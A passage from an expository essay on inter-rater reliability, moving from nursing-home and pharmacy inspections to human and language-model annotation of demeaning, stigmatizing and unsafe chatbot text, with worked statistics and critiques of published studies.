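The inspectors managed this partly by asking residents whether they felt free to put up mementos and had inviting places to sit with friends, so they didn't have to agree among themselves on what makes a room homelike. Managers complained that the same menu had passed in one home and failed in another, but Braithwaite and Braithwaite see no inconsistency if the residents of one home liked the food and those of the other didn't. Tom and Ines can't ask the mothers in Dana's office how they would take the card, so each has to imagine it, and they imagine different reactions.

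Residents' opinions can't explain all of the agreement. The Australian standard on restraint required only that staff use restraints "correctly and appropriately", and its kappas were between 0.83 and 0.87. Braithwaite and colleagues judged that over 90% of the American homes they observed between 1987 and 1991 would have failed it. American inspectors, who used their own rules, mostly passed homes where half the residents were tied up or sedated. Nobody can work out from the word "appropriately" when it is acceptable to tie a person to a chair, so the Australian inspectors must have started the job with similar views on this or developed them while doing it.

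### Hundreds of rules in America

By 1986, American inspectors had over 500 federal rules to check. A reform cut the number to 357, but a 1987 law added more, and some states had two or three times as many rules of their own. Most inspectors were therefore responsible for over a thousand rules.

The list of standards grew much as a labeling guideline does. When a home failed a vague standard that a similar home had passed, the industry complained of inconsistency and asked for tighter wording. Consumer groups agreed because they thought vague standards could not be enforced, and scientists and lawyers wanted exact definitions. Officials would split one standard into two, and later split each of those into three.

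Braithwaite and Braithwaite cite three American studies in which two teams inspected the same homes. The table gives the share of all the faults cited by either team that both teams cited:

| Place | Homes | Time between visits | Faults cited by both teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | None | 58% |
| Tennessee | 21 | One day | About 9% |
| Wisconsin | 20 | 30.5 days on average | 8% |

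The published figure for Tennessee, 25%, is slightly different because it measures the share of the official team's citations that the second team repeated. For every 100 faults the official team cited, the second team cited 200, and 25 of these matched, so both teams cited 25 of the 275 different faults.

In both Tennessee and Wisconsin, the later team found more faults than the first, so the difference is unlikely to be due to homes fixing faults before the second visit.

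### How a long list loosens judgment

Braithwaite and Braithwaite base their explanation on 103 inspections they watched in the two countries. After a visit, an Australian team could go through all 31 standards, listing good and bad points under each. If it lacked evidence on a standard, it had to collect more. It then had to explain its ratings to the home's managers, so it couldn't skip a standard unnoticed.

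Nobody can check a nursing home against every one of a thousand rules. American inspectors typically formed a view that something was wrong and then looked for a rule to cite. "What about 1220 B? Why don't we use both of them?" one said. Another estimated that inspectors used a tenth of the rules repeatedly and never used most of the rules. At the end of an inspection, the team leader ticked "met" for everything the team hadn't cited, usually without discussion. One team marked a home as meeting every dietary rule because the dietary problems looked too serious to check in the time available. The team left them for a dietician, who came two weeks later and found that the home had broken many of those rules.

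The long list also gave inspectors more discretion, which its supporters had wanted to limit. For the same fault, an inspector who thought the managers were trying hard could cite a minor rule with no real consequences, while one who didn't could cite the rule the home had broken the year before, which made the fault a repeat violation.

Narrow labels could have the same effect on raters. Suppose a team replaces "demeaning" with 40 narrower labels, and Tom now agrees with Ines that Dana's card is demeaning. He marks it "low expectations", and she marks it "stereotype about mothers". Their labels differ even though they find the card demeaning for nearly the same reason.

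Precise instructions can also produce agreement on a wrong answer. In New York, inspectors were supposed to judge from a patient's chart alone whether a pressure sore was healing. One of the two inspectors went beyond the instructions by watching the patient receive care, and found that the sore was getting worse. The evaluators counted the resulting disagreement against her. If she had relied on the chart alone, the inspectors would have agreed on the wrong answer.

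### Putting the two countries on one scale

Comparing 94% with 25% exaggerates the difference between the countries. The Australian figure counts every home that both sides rated the same, including homes that both passed. The American figure counts only faults, so it leaves out agreement on the hundreds of rules that neither team cited.

Suppose there are 500 rules, and one team cites 20 of them while the other cites 40, with 5 in common, the same proportions as in Tennessee. The teams agree about 450 rules, or 90%, which is slightly better than the blind Australian figure for "homelike environment". But they would agree about roughly 89% by chance, because both cite so few rules. Kappa, which corrects for this, is only 0.12, so the Tennessee teams still did far worse.

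The results are closer if the Australian ratings are converted into overlap among faults. If the team and the nurse each failed 20 of the 50 homes on environment and disagreed about 6, they would have both failed 17 of the 23 homes that at least one of them failed, an overlap of 74%. The best American result is 58%, from the only one of the three studies where both teams were in the home at the same time, as they were in Australia. This gap is much smaller than the one between the headline figures, and the American study covered only 13 homes.

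The Australian total score of 0.93 is also less impressive than it looks, because errors on single standards tend to cancel out when someone adds up 31 of them. If every standard is an equally good sign of a home's general quality, and two raters' scores on one standard correlate at $r$, their totals correlate at:

$$R = \frac{31r}{1 + 30r}$$

When $r$ is only 0.30, $R$ is already 0.93. The kappas for "homelike environment" and restraint are much higher than 0.30, so the inspectors agreed on at least some individual standards, but we can't tell from the total whether they agreed on all of them.

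Some of the American disagreement may have been about which heading a fault belongs under. Boyd, Addicott and colleagues (2016), in *Are inspectors' assessments reliable?*, asked 286 hospital inspectors in England to assign each of ten short descriptions of services to a heading (safety, effectiveness, caring, responsiveness or leadership) and rate it on a four-point scale. Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.79 for the ratings and 0.34 for the headings. Partial credit for near misses probably raised the alpha for ratings, but the gap is large. A hospital without interpreters, for example, is both less safe and less responsive, so inspectors can agree that the service is poor and still put it under different headings.

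American inspectors may likewise have agreed more about the condition of the homes than about which rules to cite. Braithwaite and Braithwaite concede that a longer list of rules gives inspectors more ways to cite a fault under the wrong one, but reply that the home still receives inconsistent citations. Their reply is fair where each citation carries a penalty, but inconsistency among narrow labels matters less to a labeling team that merges its 40 labels into "demeaning" before using them.

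The English results also suggest that a short list is not enough, since inspectors confused the headings even though there were only five, far fewer than 31. Boyd and colleagues observed that during real inspections, teams spent their meetings discussing ratings and rarely discussed headings. This fits the view that discussion matters more than brevity, although the inspectors in the survey answered alone.

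### Other differences between the inspectors

American teams included pharmacists, dieticians and social workers, who tended to find faults in their own fields. The teams also expected to defend their citations against company lawyers, whereas Australian homes rarely went to court. The Australian inspectors knew that a senior nurse was rating the same home alongside them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

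One Wisconsin project partly controls for nationality. Five pairs of American professionals scored nine nursing homes on just 11 criteria, with an average reliability of 0.78, so Americans could evidently agree about homes when they had few criteria. In later work on 65 homes, a version of this measure had a correlation of only 0.12 with the number of faults that government inspectors cited. The project doesn't prove that a shorter rulebook would have fixed the inspections, because giving a home a similar overall score is easier than finding the same faults in it.

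The Australian system also differed from the American one in several ways. It had fewer standards and broader wording, prescribed fewer steps for gathering evidence, relied more on residents and didn't sample them randomly. Any of these differences may or may not have helped. Braithwaite and Braithwaite write that their hypothesis may be untrue, since every study had a small sample and design flaws, but their fieldwork makes them doubt that it is untrue.

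### One text in different states

Braithwaite and Braithwaite acknowledge the study's most important limitation for this question, which is that it compared each nurse with inspectors from the same state. It therefore doesn't show that an inspector trained in Sydney would give a home the same ratings as one trained in Melbourne. From their fieldwork, they were inclined to agree with critics who saw serious problems of consistency between states.

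They give no figures for this. If they are right, inspectors across the country used the same 31 standards, but only inspectors within the same state shared a way of applying them. That is evidence against the text account and fits the initiation account. It also fits the habit account if trainers in each state corrected different things.

Most directors of the inspected Australian nursing homes (93%) had also attended a course on the standards. When 410 of them rated their own homes soon after an inspection, they agreed with the inspectors on 92% of ratings on average. The courses make it hard to credit this agreement to the wording of the standards alone, and some directors may already have known what the inspectors had decided.

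Inspectors can also agree because none of them looks very hard. Under one standard, residents should keep control of their money. Inspectors usually asked a manager how the home handled accounts, looked at some documents and asked residents whether they had any problems. Two teams that did this would reach the same rating. If one team audited the accounts and discovered theft, its correct rating would lower reliability. American inspectors watched staff hand out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more, which Australian inspectors consistently missed on their visits.

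### Eight health centres in Uganda

A Ugandan study avoids some of these difficulties because all the inspectors used the same detailed instrument in the same buildings. Sekayombya, Nahamya and colleagues (2019), in *Inter-rater reliability and validity of good pharmacy practices measures*, sent four pairs of inspectors to the pharmacies of eight government health centres. Each pair had one inspector from the national drug authority's central level and one based in a district. A senior inspector accompanied every pair, and his independent ratings served as the gold standard.

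The instrument had 67 measures. To receive a certificate, a pharmacy had to pass every critical measure and more than half of the major ones.

| Decision | Senior inspector | Central inspectors | District inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Not certified | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Same decision as the senior inspector | | 8 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The district inspectors certified four pharmacies that the senior inspector refused, and refused the one he certified. In each of the four, their answers differed from his on a single critical measure concerning the premises, which was enough to reverse the decision under the pass-or-fail rule. Across all 67 measures, median agreement with him was 71% for both kinds of inspector.

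The central inspectors' perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. Someone who refused every pharmacy without looking would have matched the senior inspector in seven of the eight cases. The senior inspector was also a central inspector, so the score may show that central inspectors judge alike rather than correctly. Sekayombya and colleagues suggest that district inspectors were more lenient because they knew from experience how little money such facilities have. Their leniency could be a mistake or reflect a different view of what can fairly be asked of a poor health centre.

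There were only four inspectors of each kind, so individual temperament might explain the gap. In all five pharmacies where the two kinds of inspector disagreed, the central one agreed with the senior inspector. If each kind were equally likely to agree with the senior inspector, a five-to-nothing split in either direction would occur about once in 16 tries.

The study also provides evidence for precise wording. Sekayombya and colleagues classed 42 measures as objective and 25 as subjective, meaning they required personal judgment. Median agreement between paired inspectors was 73% for objective measures and 56% for subjective ones. Median agreement with the senior inspector was 78% and 50%, respectively. Counting stock is easier than judging whether a storeroom is clean enough, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. But these results are hard to reconcile with a general claim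 that subjective standards are more reliable.

### A loose instrument and a tight one

The Dutch health inspectorate used a lightly structured instrument for hospitals and a highly structured one for nursing homes. Tuijn, Robben and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluating instruments for regulation of health care in the Netherlands*, compared the judgments inspectors made with each.

With the light instrument, inspectors discussed widely varying topics during their visits and sometimes left out indicators of possible risks. In the 2014 doctoral thesis *The quality of regulatory judgments of health care inspectors*, Tuijn reports that reliability couldn't be calculated for this instrument and concludes that the structured one is preferable. But inspectors using either instrument meant different things by the same judgment, and Tuijn and colleagues call for both explicit standards and training. In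 the later trial, they found that a consensus meeting raised reliability but a revised instrument did not.

Hospitals and nursing homes differ too much for this comparison to isolate the effect of structure, but it does show that the Australian result is ambiguous. The Australian standards were loosely worded, but teams had to rate all 31 and defend each rating. The lightly structured Dutch instrument apparently let inspectors skip a topic altogether. American inspectors, with a thousand rules, had much the same freedom because nobody expected them to give evidence for each tick.

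A labeling team can therefore keep its questions broad without letting raters choose which to answer. For every output, it might require a yes or no to each of three questions: does the output insult a group, does it assume the group is less able or less honest, and would it exclude anyone? Tom would then have to answer the question about ability before he could pass Dana's card as a compliment. He might still answer no, but the team would know exactly which question he and Ines disagreed on.

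## Can someone who has only the text reproduce the labels?

Suppose another laboratory wants to check the labels on the 10,000 chatbot outputs. It downloads the guideline, including entries 14 and 15, hires five raters who have never met Tom or Ines, and asks them to label the same outputs. If the new labels differ from the old ones, the first team was probably relying on something it didn't publish.

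### Krippendorff's condition

In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a paper on using a text-labeling program to measure agreement between raters, Krippendorff uses "replicability" to mean that other people can reproduce the labels. He distinguishes it from stability, which means that one rater gives the same labels twice, and from accuracy, which means that the labels match a trusted standard. He recommends measuring replicability because trusted standards are rare, and a team that had one for every item wouldn't need raters.

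To test whether someone who has only the text can reproduce the labels, a team needs raters who work independently, without discussing the task, and follow the same written instructions and nothing else. The raters' qualifications must be common enough that the team could replace any rater. If the raters were trained, the team must be able to describe the training so that someone elsewhere can repeat it.

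Krippendorff also lists ways to break these conditions. A team might choose raters who are close acquaintances, train them thoroughly without documenting the training, let them discuss how to read the instructions, or settle doubts by consensus. He says all of these make agreement deceptively high. The raters do agree, but their kappa misleads readers who use it to predict how well other people using the same instructions would agree. If Tom and Ines decide over lunch that jokes about accountants never count as demeaning, they will match on every such joke and their kappa will rise. The raters in the other laboratory had no part in that decision, so the higher kappa isn't evidence that they would agree too.

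In 2014 the computational linguist Stefan Riezler raised a related objection, which Hiippala, Alikhani and colleagues apply to their own work in *AI2D-RST* (2019). Their dataset describes the structure of 1,000 primary-school science diagrams. The expert raters helped develop the labeling scheme by discussing examples, and the team recorded the results in a guide. Hiippala and colleagues concede that this violates several of Krippendorff's principles. Following Riezler, they say such discussions probably give raters implicit knowledge, which increases agreement but makes the labels harder to reproduce, and that their own labels are therefore likely to be somewhat circular.

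The circularity is clearest when a team uses agreement to support a theory. Suppose a team believes that praise is demeaning if it depends on low expectations. It teaches raters this theory, then reports a kappa of 0.9 as evidence that readers can recognize demeaning praise. The raters' agreement can't confirm the theory, because the team taught them to apply it. Bernts and Hak raise a similar worry about training artefacts, although the rules they describe weren't based on a theory.

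Hiippala and colleagues suggest avoiding this circularity by giving untrained people a task that doesn't use the scheme's concepts, such as judging whether certain parts of a diagram seem to belong together. For Dana's card, a team could ask strangers how well the writer had expected Dana to do. If most of them answer "badly", the team has evidence that the writer had low expectations, and its own training can't have produced that evidence. The team would still have to argue that low expectations are demeaning.

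Hiippala and colleagues also offer a defense, which they take from other computational linguists. Krippendorff's field, content analysis, treats labeling as an experiment to test whether people can consistently detect a property in a text, while computational linguists often label texts to train and test algorithms. This defense works for a team that only wants a filter that imitates its own five raters, but not for one that publishes the claim that 8.6% of a chatbot's outputs are demeaning, because readers need to know what the raters counted.

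### Training that can be passed on

Krippendorff's condition allows training as long as another team can repeat it, so the guideline doesn't have to work by itself. A labeling practice could be replicable even if no text could teach it to someone who only read it.

A team could publish its practice items in order, with the gold labels, the reasons for them and a script for the trainer. Another laboratory would then run the same course with its own recruits, who would still have to do the practice themselves. Ariel and Laban's two outsiders learned to score from something like a short correspondence course.

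Raters who take a published course do more than read it, because they also label items and receive corrections. A supporter of the text account would overlook this by calling the course just more text.

A course is also harder to document than a guideline. When Tom objects that mothers of three are simply busy, the trainer has to answer him. A script can include that answer, but not answers to objections that nobody raised the first time. The second laboratory's trainer also has to learn how to judge new cases. If Australian inspectors did apply the same 31 standards differently in different states, their trainers may have been the reason.

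### A newcomer in the third round

*Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (Baes, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent case of a newcomer trying to reproduce the labels. Two psychology professors and two doctoral students judged whether news passages and Reddit posts that mentioned conditions such as schizophrenia or ADHD contained stigma. They had a codebook with definitions, decision rules and examples.

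In the second round, three raters labeled 120 texts and gave a unanimous answer on 62% of them. A doctoral student then took over from one of the professors. In the third round, the three raters were unanimous on only 39% of 150 texts, and AC1 fell from 0.62 to 0.22. Baes and colleagues attribute the fall to the newcomer, whose agreement with both returning raters was low. However, kappa, which can be worked out from the published rates, gives a different picture:

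| Pair of raters in the third round | Same answer | AC1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two returning raters | 104 of 150 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| The newcomer and one returning rater | 81 of 150 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| The newcomer and the other returning rater | 83 of 150 | 0.11 | 0.24 |

The newcomer agreed with each colleague less than the colleagues agreed with each other, as measured by AC1, but kappa was similarly low for every pair.

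The coefficients differ because the newcomer found stigma in 100 texts, while the returning raters found it in 45 and 37. The rates imply that the newcomer missed only 7 of the first colleague's 45 texts and 2 of the second's 37. They also imply that the newcomer flagged more than 60 texts that the first colleague had not, and more than 60 that the second had not. The newcomer was therefore much less strict, but not erratic. The returning raters were both strict and flagged similar numbers of texts, but only 18 texts appeared on both of their lists.

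Baes and colleagues also changed the guidelines for the same round, adding an explicit rule that a text must display stigma rather than merely discuss it. The returning raters gave the same answer on 68% of texts before the rule and 69% after it, so the rule didn't noticeably help them, although the two batches contained different texts. The newcomer had the rule from the start and still applied a very different threshold. That fits the view that raters learn how strict to be from other raters, but this newcomer may simply have been lenient. The team held a training exercise on a related distinction before the fourth round, but reports round-by-round agreement only for the second and third.

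Experienced people can also disagree when they start from written instructions. In *DepreSym* (2023), a psychologist and two computer scientists judged whether sentences gave information about a person's symptoms of depression. They labeled sentences for the first three of 21 symptoms from the instructions, and their agreement was low. They then held a briefing to resolve ambiguities. Over all 21 symptoms, alpha was 0.60, still below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667. If they kept no record of the briefing, another laboratory would have to start from the same instructions and would probably also get low agreement.

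### When newcomers do well

Raters sometimes manage with a manual alone. *Comprehensive Supersense Disambiguation of English Prepositions and Possessives* (2018) tested a scheme with 47 labels for the meanings of small words such as "at" and "for". In "Vernon works at Grunnings", "at" marks Grunnings as Vernon's employer but presents it as a place, so raters record both meanings. Five raters labeled two chapters of *The Little Prince*. Four had helped develop the scheme to varying degrees, while the fifth had learned it only from the manual.

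On average, two raters agreed on 74% of the labels for the situation and 81% of those for the word's own meaning. A rater's background had no obvious relationship to their agreement with the others. So a written manual evidently conveyed a complicated scheme to at least one reader. But all five raters were researchers with advanced training in linguistics, and they had three practice rounds on passages from the same book. The labels also aren't value-laden. Linguists already know most of the distinctions the manual draws, but their training wouldn't tell them how strict to be about backhanded praise.

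Later raters agreed less often when using the scheme. For *PASTRIE* (2021), linguistics graduate students applied it to Reddit posts in international English, and pairs of raters agreed on 59% and 68% of labels. The researchers suggest that the posts were harder to label than *The Little Prince*. One of the original five raters could test this by labeling a sample of the posts. If that person agreed with the students no more often than the students agreed with each other, the lower agreement would probably be due to the text.

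The best-known result in favor of outsiders comes from a 2022 OpenAI paper by Ouyang and colleagues. Contractors who compared model outputs agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and a separate group, whose judgments weren't used to train the models, agreed with each other about 77% of the time. If the second group had only the written instructions, this would be good evidence that raters don't need a programme's training.

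The paper doesn't establish that. The outsiders came from the same vendors and skipped the screening test, but they may still have been trained. Ouyang and colleagues don't say whether the outsiders had the same onboarding and shared chat room as the first group. The 77% measures how often the outsiders agreed with one another, not how often they agreed with the first group. Two groups can each agree internally and still prefer different outputs, as the raters who learned to take the first or last theme would have done.

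### Language models as readers of guidelines

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can also take the newcomer's place. Researchers can give it a guideline knowing it has never attended a calibration meeting. They can also change one sentence of the guideline and have the model relabel everything with no memory of the previous attempt.

But a model has more than the text to go on. Its developers trained it on an enormous amount of human writing, including arguments about what is rude or demeaning, and many developers also tune their models on raters' judgments. A model might therefore match trained raters without relying on the guideline, much as Tom can recognize open abuse without instructions. It could also misapply a clear instruction, so its failure to match them doesn't prove that the guideline left something out.

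*To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc, 2024; updated April 2026) adds that human raters can ask for clarification when a case is ambiguous, which models labeling a batch normally can't do. It therefore recommends far more detailed instructions for models than for people. It also describes models as interpreting only what is explicitly stated and having no access to implicit knowledge of a field. That seems too strong, since models can often label texts reasonably well without being given a definition.

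It is more informative to compare a model with itself, because its background stays the same when the guideline changes. Baes and colleagues did this in May 2026 with four models and a final set of 470 texts, 87 of which the team had labeled as stigmatizing after discussion. They first asked each model whether a text contained stigma, without explaining the term. In other runs they added a one-sentence definition, ten examples, or both, and finally the rules that the human raters had used for hard cases. The published rates imply these kappas between the models and the team's final labels:

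| Text given to the model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| With a definition | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| With examples | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| With a definition and examples | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| With a definition, examples and rules | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

None of the models came close to reproducing the labels, and the model that did best was given only the question. Each kappa has a margin of error of roughly ±0.1, so the smaller differences may be noise. The kappas are in about the same range as those between the human raters in the third round, although the final labels also reflect the raters' discussions and cover more texts.

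Baes and colleagues conclude that the rules substantially improved precision and accuracy. For Claude, adding the rules to the definition and examples cut the number of harmless texts it flagged from 86 to 47, but it also cut the number of stigmatizing texts it found from 47 to 31, out of 87. The rules mostly made the model flag fewer texts, which raises accuracy whenever most texts are harmless. A model that never flagged anything would have been right 81.5% of the time, more often than any of the four, while Claude's best accuracy was 78.1%.

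The examples may have helped so little because all ten contained stigma. Like gold items that all fall on one side of a boundary, they didn't show the models where stigma ends. They were also standalone sentences, many based on questionnaires about attitudes to mental illness, and didn't come from the team's own disputes. A better test of whether past rulings help would give a model pairs of similar texts that the raters had argued over, with the decision and the reason for each.

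The test was hard for the models partly because, in the last round, the researchers deliberately picked texts on which Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 disagreed. The models would probably do better on ordinary posts. They also had the most trouble with the texts that human raters found hard. They were wrong about 24% of the time on texts the raters had found easy and 51% of the time on the 48 hardest, which is no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question.

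### Which parts of a practice the text carries

Written rules helped the same models much more on another task, which was labeling whether someone in each of the 87 stigmatizing texts was expressing stigma, experiencing it, or both.

| Model, May 2026 | Correct with a definition and examples | Correct once the rules were added |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45 of 87 | 59 of 87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60 of 87 | 71 of 87 |
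| Gemini 3 Flash | 48 of 87 | 70 of 87 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 52 of 87 | 50 of 87 |

This distinction is partly a convention. When people turn a stereotype on themselves, for example by writing that their illness makes them a burden, the team counts the text as both expressing and experiencing stigma. A reader would be unlikely to guess this rule but can easily apply it once told. FairPrism's rule about "very demeaning" is also a convention. Deciding whether a text is stigmatizing at all takes more judgment, and on that question the written rules made the models stricter but didn't bring their labels much closer to the team's.

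Cheng and colleagues report larger gains from text. In their workflow, SILICON, people first discuss disputed items and refine the guideline over several rounds. Experts then label a sample, and the researchers choose a model by comparing several models' labels with the experts'. They tried it on nine tasks from management research. On the six for which they wrote the guideline themselves, kappa between models and human labels was 0.1 to 0.5 higher with a refined guideline than with one written in a single attempt. So the discussions improved the models' labels through the guideline text, just as Mao and colleagues' workbook improved those of the two older models.

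Some of such a gain could come from better human labels. Cheng and colleagues point out that a model can agree more often with people without getting closer to the truth, because the human labels are imperfect too. For a yes-or-no label, suppose the model is right with probability $t$, the human label is right with probability $q$, and their mistakes are independent. They then agree with probability:

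$$R = tq + (1-t)(1-q)$$

If $t$ stays at 0.8 while better instructions raise $q$ from 0.7 to 0.9, agreement rises from 62% to 74%, even though the model is no better. A team can rule this out by comparing both versions of the guideline against the same human labels.

### Matching raters who don't match each other

Researchers often test whether a model agrees with people as well as people agree with each other, but this test is very easy to pass if the people hardly agree. Sayyad and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate recordings of their voice agent on eight scales. They reported in 2026 that on five of the scales, it agreed with the three human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. But the average correlation between two human raters on those five scales was only 0.01 to 0.17. The scales concern sound and delivery rather than values, but the same problem arises with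 any label on which raters disagree widely.

The model also seems to have interpreted some of the scales differently from the human raters. When the researchers distorted eight recordings by cutting off the loudest peaks, the raters lowered their scores for audio clarity on all eight. The model didn't lower its clarity score on any of them, but on four it lowered its scores for natural delivery and overall fidelity, which the raters didn't change. On those four, the distortion lowered both sets of scores but under different headings, as happened with the English hospital inspectors.

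### Training without text

A model can also learn from labels without a guideline, which comes close to what the habit account describes. Baes and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on stigma labels from another team, which had labeled people's answers to a chatbot's interview questions about a fictional character with depression. The model was right on 92% of new answers from the same interviews but on only 31% of the news passages and Reddit posts. It flagged about three quarters of those passages and posts, and its agreement with the new team's labels was slightly worse than chance.

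Baes and colleagues suspect that the model had learned superficial cues, such as any evaluative talk about mental illness. In the interviews such talk was probably a good sign of stigma, but a newspaper article about schizophrenia can contain plenty of it without being stigmatizing. The two teams may also have meant somewhat different things by stigma. Either way, the model had learned to label very consistently with one team's practice, but nothing it learned carried over to the other's.

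Further training on the new team's labels stopped the model from flagging too many texts, but it then found only 25 of the 87 stigmatizing ones. The model had few positive examples to learn from, so this is a weak test of how much such training can help.

### Sending the rater along with the text

A laboratory that uses a model as its rater can publish the rater as well as the guideline if the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) are open. Cheng and colleagues recommend keeping an open model in reserve, because a company can withdraw a closed model, and then nobody can reproduce its labels. For every task on which a closed model did best, they found at least one open model whose performance was not detectably different. But a modest difference could easily go undetected in samples of 100 to 200 documents, the size they consider sufficient.

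Another laboratory could download the open model and the guideline and get nearly the same labels. In Krippendorff's terms, that would demonstrate stability, because the same rater would have done the work twice. To test replicability, the laboratory would have to use different models or different people. Different models may not be independent, because their developers trained them on much of the same writing. If three models label Dana's card a compliment, they may all have learned the same common way of reading such remarks, so the laboratory would still need to ask people who had seen only the guideline.

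## Whose judgment do raters learn, and what happens to dissent?

Someone had to decide that Dana's card is demeaning before anyone could publish entry 14. In the invented programme, the manager made that decision, although three of the five raters had scored the card 0. Once the card becomes a gold item, every new rater learns the manager's answer, and a recruit who scores it 0, as the majority did, loses a point. If raters learn much of a label's meaning from gold labels and rulings, the people who write these decide much of what the label means.

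### A public text and a private interpretation

This matters most when a guideline is supposed to express values that the public has endorsed. Suppose a company asks 1,000 citizens how its chatbot should behave, and 900 endorse the sentence "The chatbot should not demean anyone." The company publishes the result and puts the sentence at the top of its guideline. The citizens never saw Dana's card, and perhaps only 400 of them would have called it demeaning. The manager's ruling would then contradict the other 600, who wouldn't know because they voted before the ruling existed.

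The ruling may still be right. People often endorse a principle without working out what it implies, and some of the 600 might change their minds after hearing Ines. But the company can claim only that the public endorsed a sentence and that its raters apply it consistently, not that the public endorsed the company's treatment of backhanded compliments. A high kappa makes the problem harder to notice because it suggests that the sentence had one clear meaning all along.

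Leaving interpretation to specialists is normal. Legislators pass a law, and judges decide what it covers. But judges usually publish their reasons, and the losing side can often appeal. In rating projects, gold items tend to stay secret because a published test is easy to pass, and a ruling on a disputed label may be recorded only in the team's chat.

### Experts against 104 raters

A Google Research dataset shows how far gold labels can differ from the views of a varied group of people. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected safety ratings for 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They recruited 123 Americans of different ages and ethnic groups, each of whom rated every conversation, and dropped 19 for poor work. For the gold labels, one in-house expert labeled each conversation and five others verified the label.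 The experts belong to the group that writes rater guidelines and oversees safety evaluations, so the same group wrote the guidelines and decided what counted as applying them correctly.

Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, compared the gold labels with the majority view of the remaining 104 raters. Their percentages imply these counts:

| | Experts: safe | Experts: unsafe |
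|---|---|---|
| Majority of raters: safe | 161 | 105 |
| Majority of raters: unsafe | 14 | 70 |

The raters and experts disagreed on 119 conversations (34%), with a kappa of only 0.32. The experts were usually stricter. In one conversation, a user asked why Asian people are so scrawny, and the chatbot asked why the user wanted to know. Seventy of the 104 raters called this safe, while the experts called it unsafe because of bias. In another, a user chatted about setting off fireworks on the Fourth of July. The experts marked it unsafe because fireworks are regulated goods, although fireworks laws differ from state to state.

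Raters and experts cited the company's policy guidelines about equally often, but largely for different conversations. Wang and colleagues suggest treating such gaps as differences in expertise, since the experts know the company's policies and the raters know how harm looks from their own place in society. That explains the fireworks case well, because nobody could work out a policy on regulated goods from the word "unsafe". It is less convincing for the question about Asian people, where both sides were judging bias and one may have judged it badly.

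This result also complicates the worry that experts silence the public. Replacing the company's gold labels with the majority vote of a deliberately varied group would have changed 105 conversations from unsafe to safe, and many of the experts' objections in such cases concerned bias.

### How much does background explain?

Critics of rater training argue that people disagree partly because they have led different lives, so training can remove more than random noise. One conversation in the dataset fits that view well. A user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would wait. Among Black raters, 71% called this unsafe, compared with 70% of Latine raters, 59% of Asian raters and 44% of White raters.

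Taking a majority vote would widen the gap. At these rates, three randomly chosen Black raters would have a majority for "unsafe" about 80% of the time, compared with about 41% for three White raters. However, there were only 23 Black and 25 White raters, so chance alone would produce a difference in rates this large about one time in 20, and Wang and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration. Across the whole dataset, every ethnic group had similarly low agreement with the experts, with kappa-like scores between 0.16 and 0.22.

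A larger study, *Just a Strange Pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), found differences in average ratings of AI-generated images. Its 637 participants each rated about 50 images for harm from 0 to 4, once as they saw the images themselves and once as they thought others would see them.

| Raters | Harm to themselves | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 |
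| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |

Women's two scores were closer together than men's. The researchers suspected that women were reacting to images of women, so they removed 350 sexual or gender-related images, but the difference hardly changed. The difference between White and other raters also hardly changed when they removed images depicting race or nationality. This suggests that people objecting to pictures of their own group doesn't fully explain the differences, which are modest, at most 0.4 of a point between the groups in the table.

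Low agreement by itself doesn't show that groups disagree. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compares several datasets, including the chatbot conversations, rated for safety, and a much larger set of social media comments, rated for toxicity. Agreement was similarly poor in both, with alphas of 0.24 and 0.27. Raters' background, especially age, strongly predicted the toxicity ratings but only weakly predicted the safety ratings.

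Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, make the most careful attempt to separate background from individual temperament. They analyzed four datasets of hateful, offensive or toxic text, and allowed for some raters simply being stricter than others. In one dataset, 262 raters gave about 50 labels each. If one very strict rater is 70, treating those 50 labels as independent will make one person's strictness look like evidence about old people.

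With this precaution, no characteristic such as age, gender or ethnicity had a clear effect by itself in two of the datasets, but some had an effect in combination with other factors. In one dataset, hateful words raised older raters' scores more than younger raters' scores. In the other, older raters tended to give lower hate ratings than younger raters among conservatives, but higher ratings among liberals. An average over all older raters would hide this pattern.

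In the third dataset, Maurer and colleagues split raters who had rated the same texts into two equal groups with similar backgrounds. Only about half of the effects they found appeared in both groups. A team that replaces its raters with people of the same ages, genders and nationalities therefore can't count on getting the same disagreements.

The fourth was the toxicity dataset in which age had seemed so important. Here the only individual characteristics with a consistent effect were whether raters were fine with seeing a comment and whether they wanted it removed. Both questions are close to asking whether the comment is toxic, so it isn't surprising that they predict the answer. They may also hide an effect of age. If older people more often want comments removed, age will add little to an analysis that already includes that preference. Maurer and colleagues also used a method designed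 to suppress small and uncertain effects, so they may have missed some real ones.

Background therefore matters for some labels and some texts, but it poorly predicts how any particular person will label. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of this research, warns against inferring an individual's labels from their group's average. A team that hired one Black rater to represent Black opinion on the lynching conversation would have a 29% chance of hiring someone who didn't call it unsafe.

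### The case against training disagreement away

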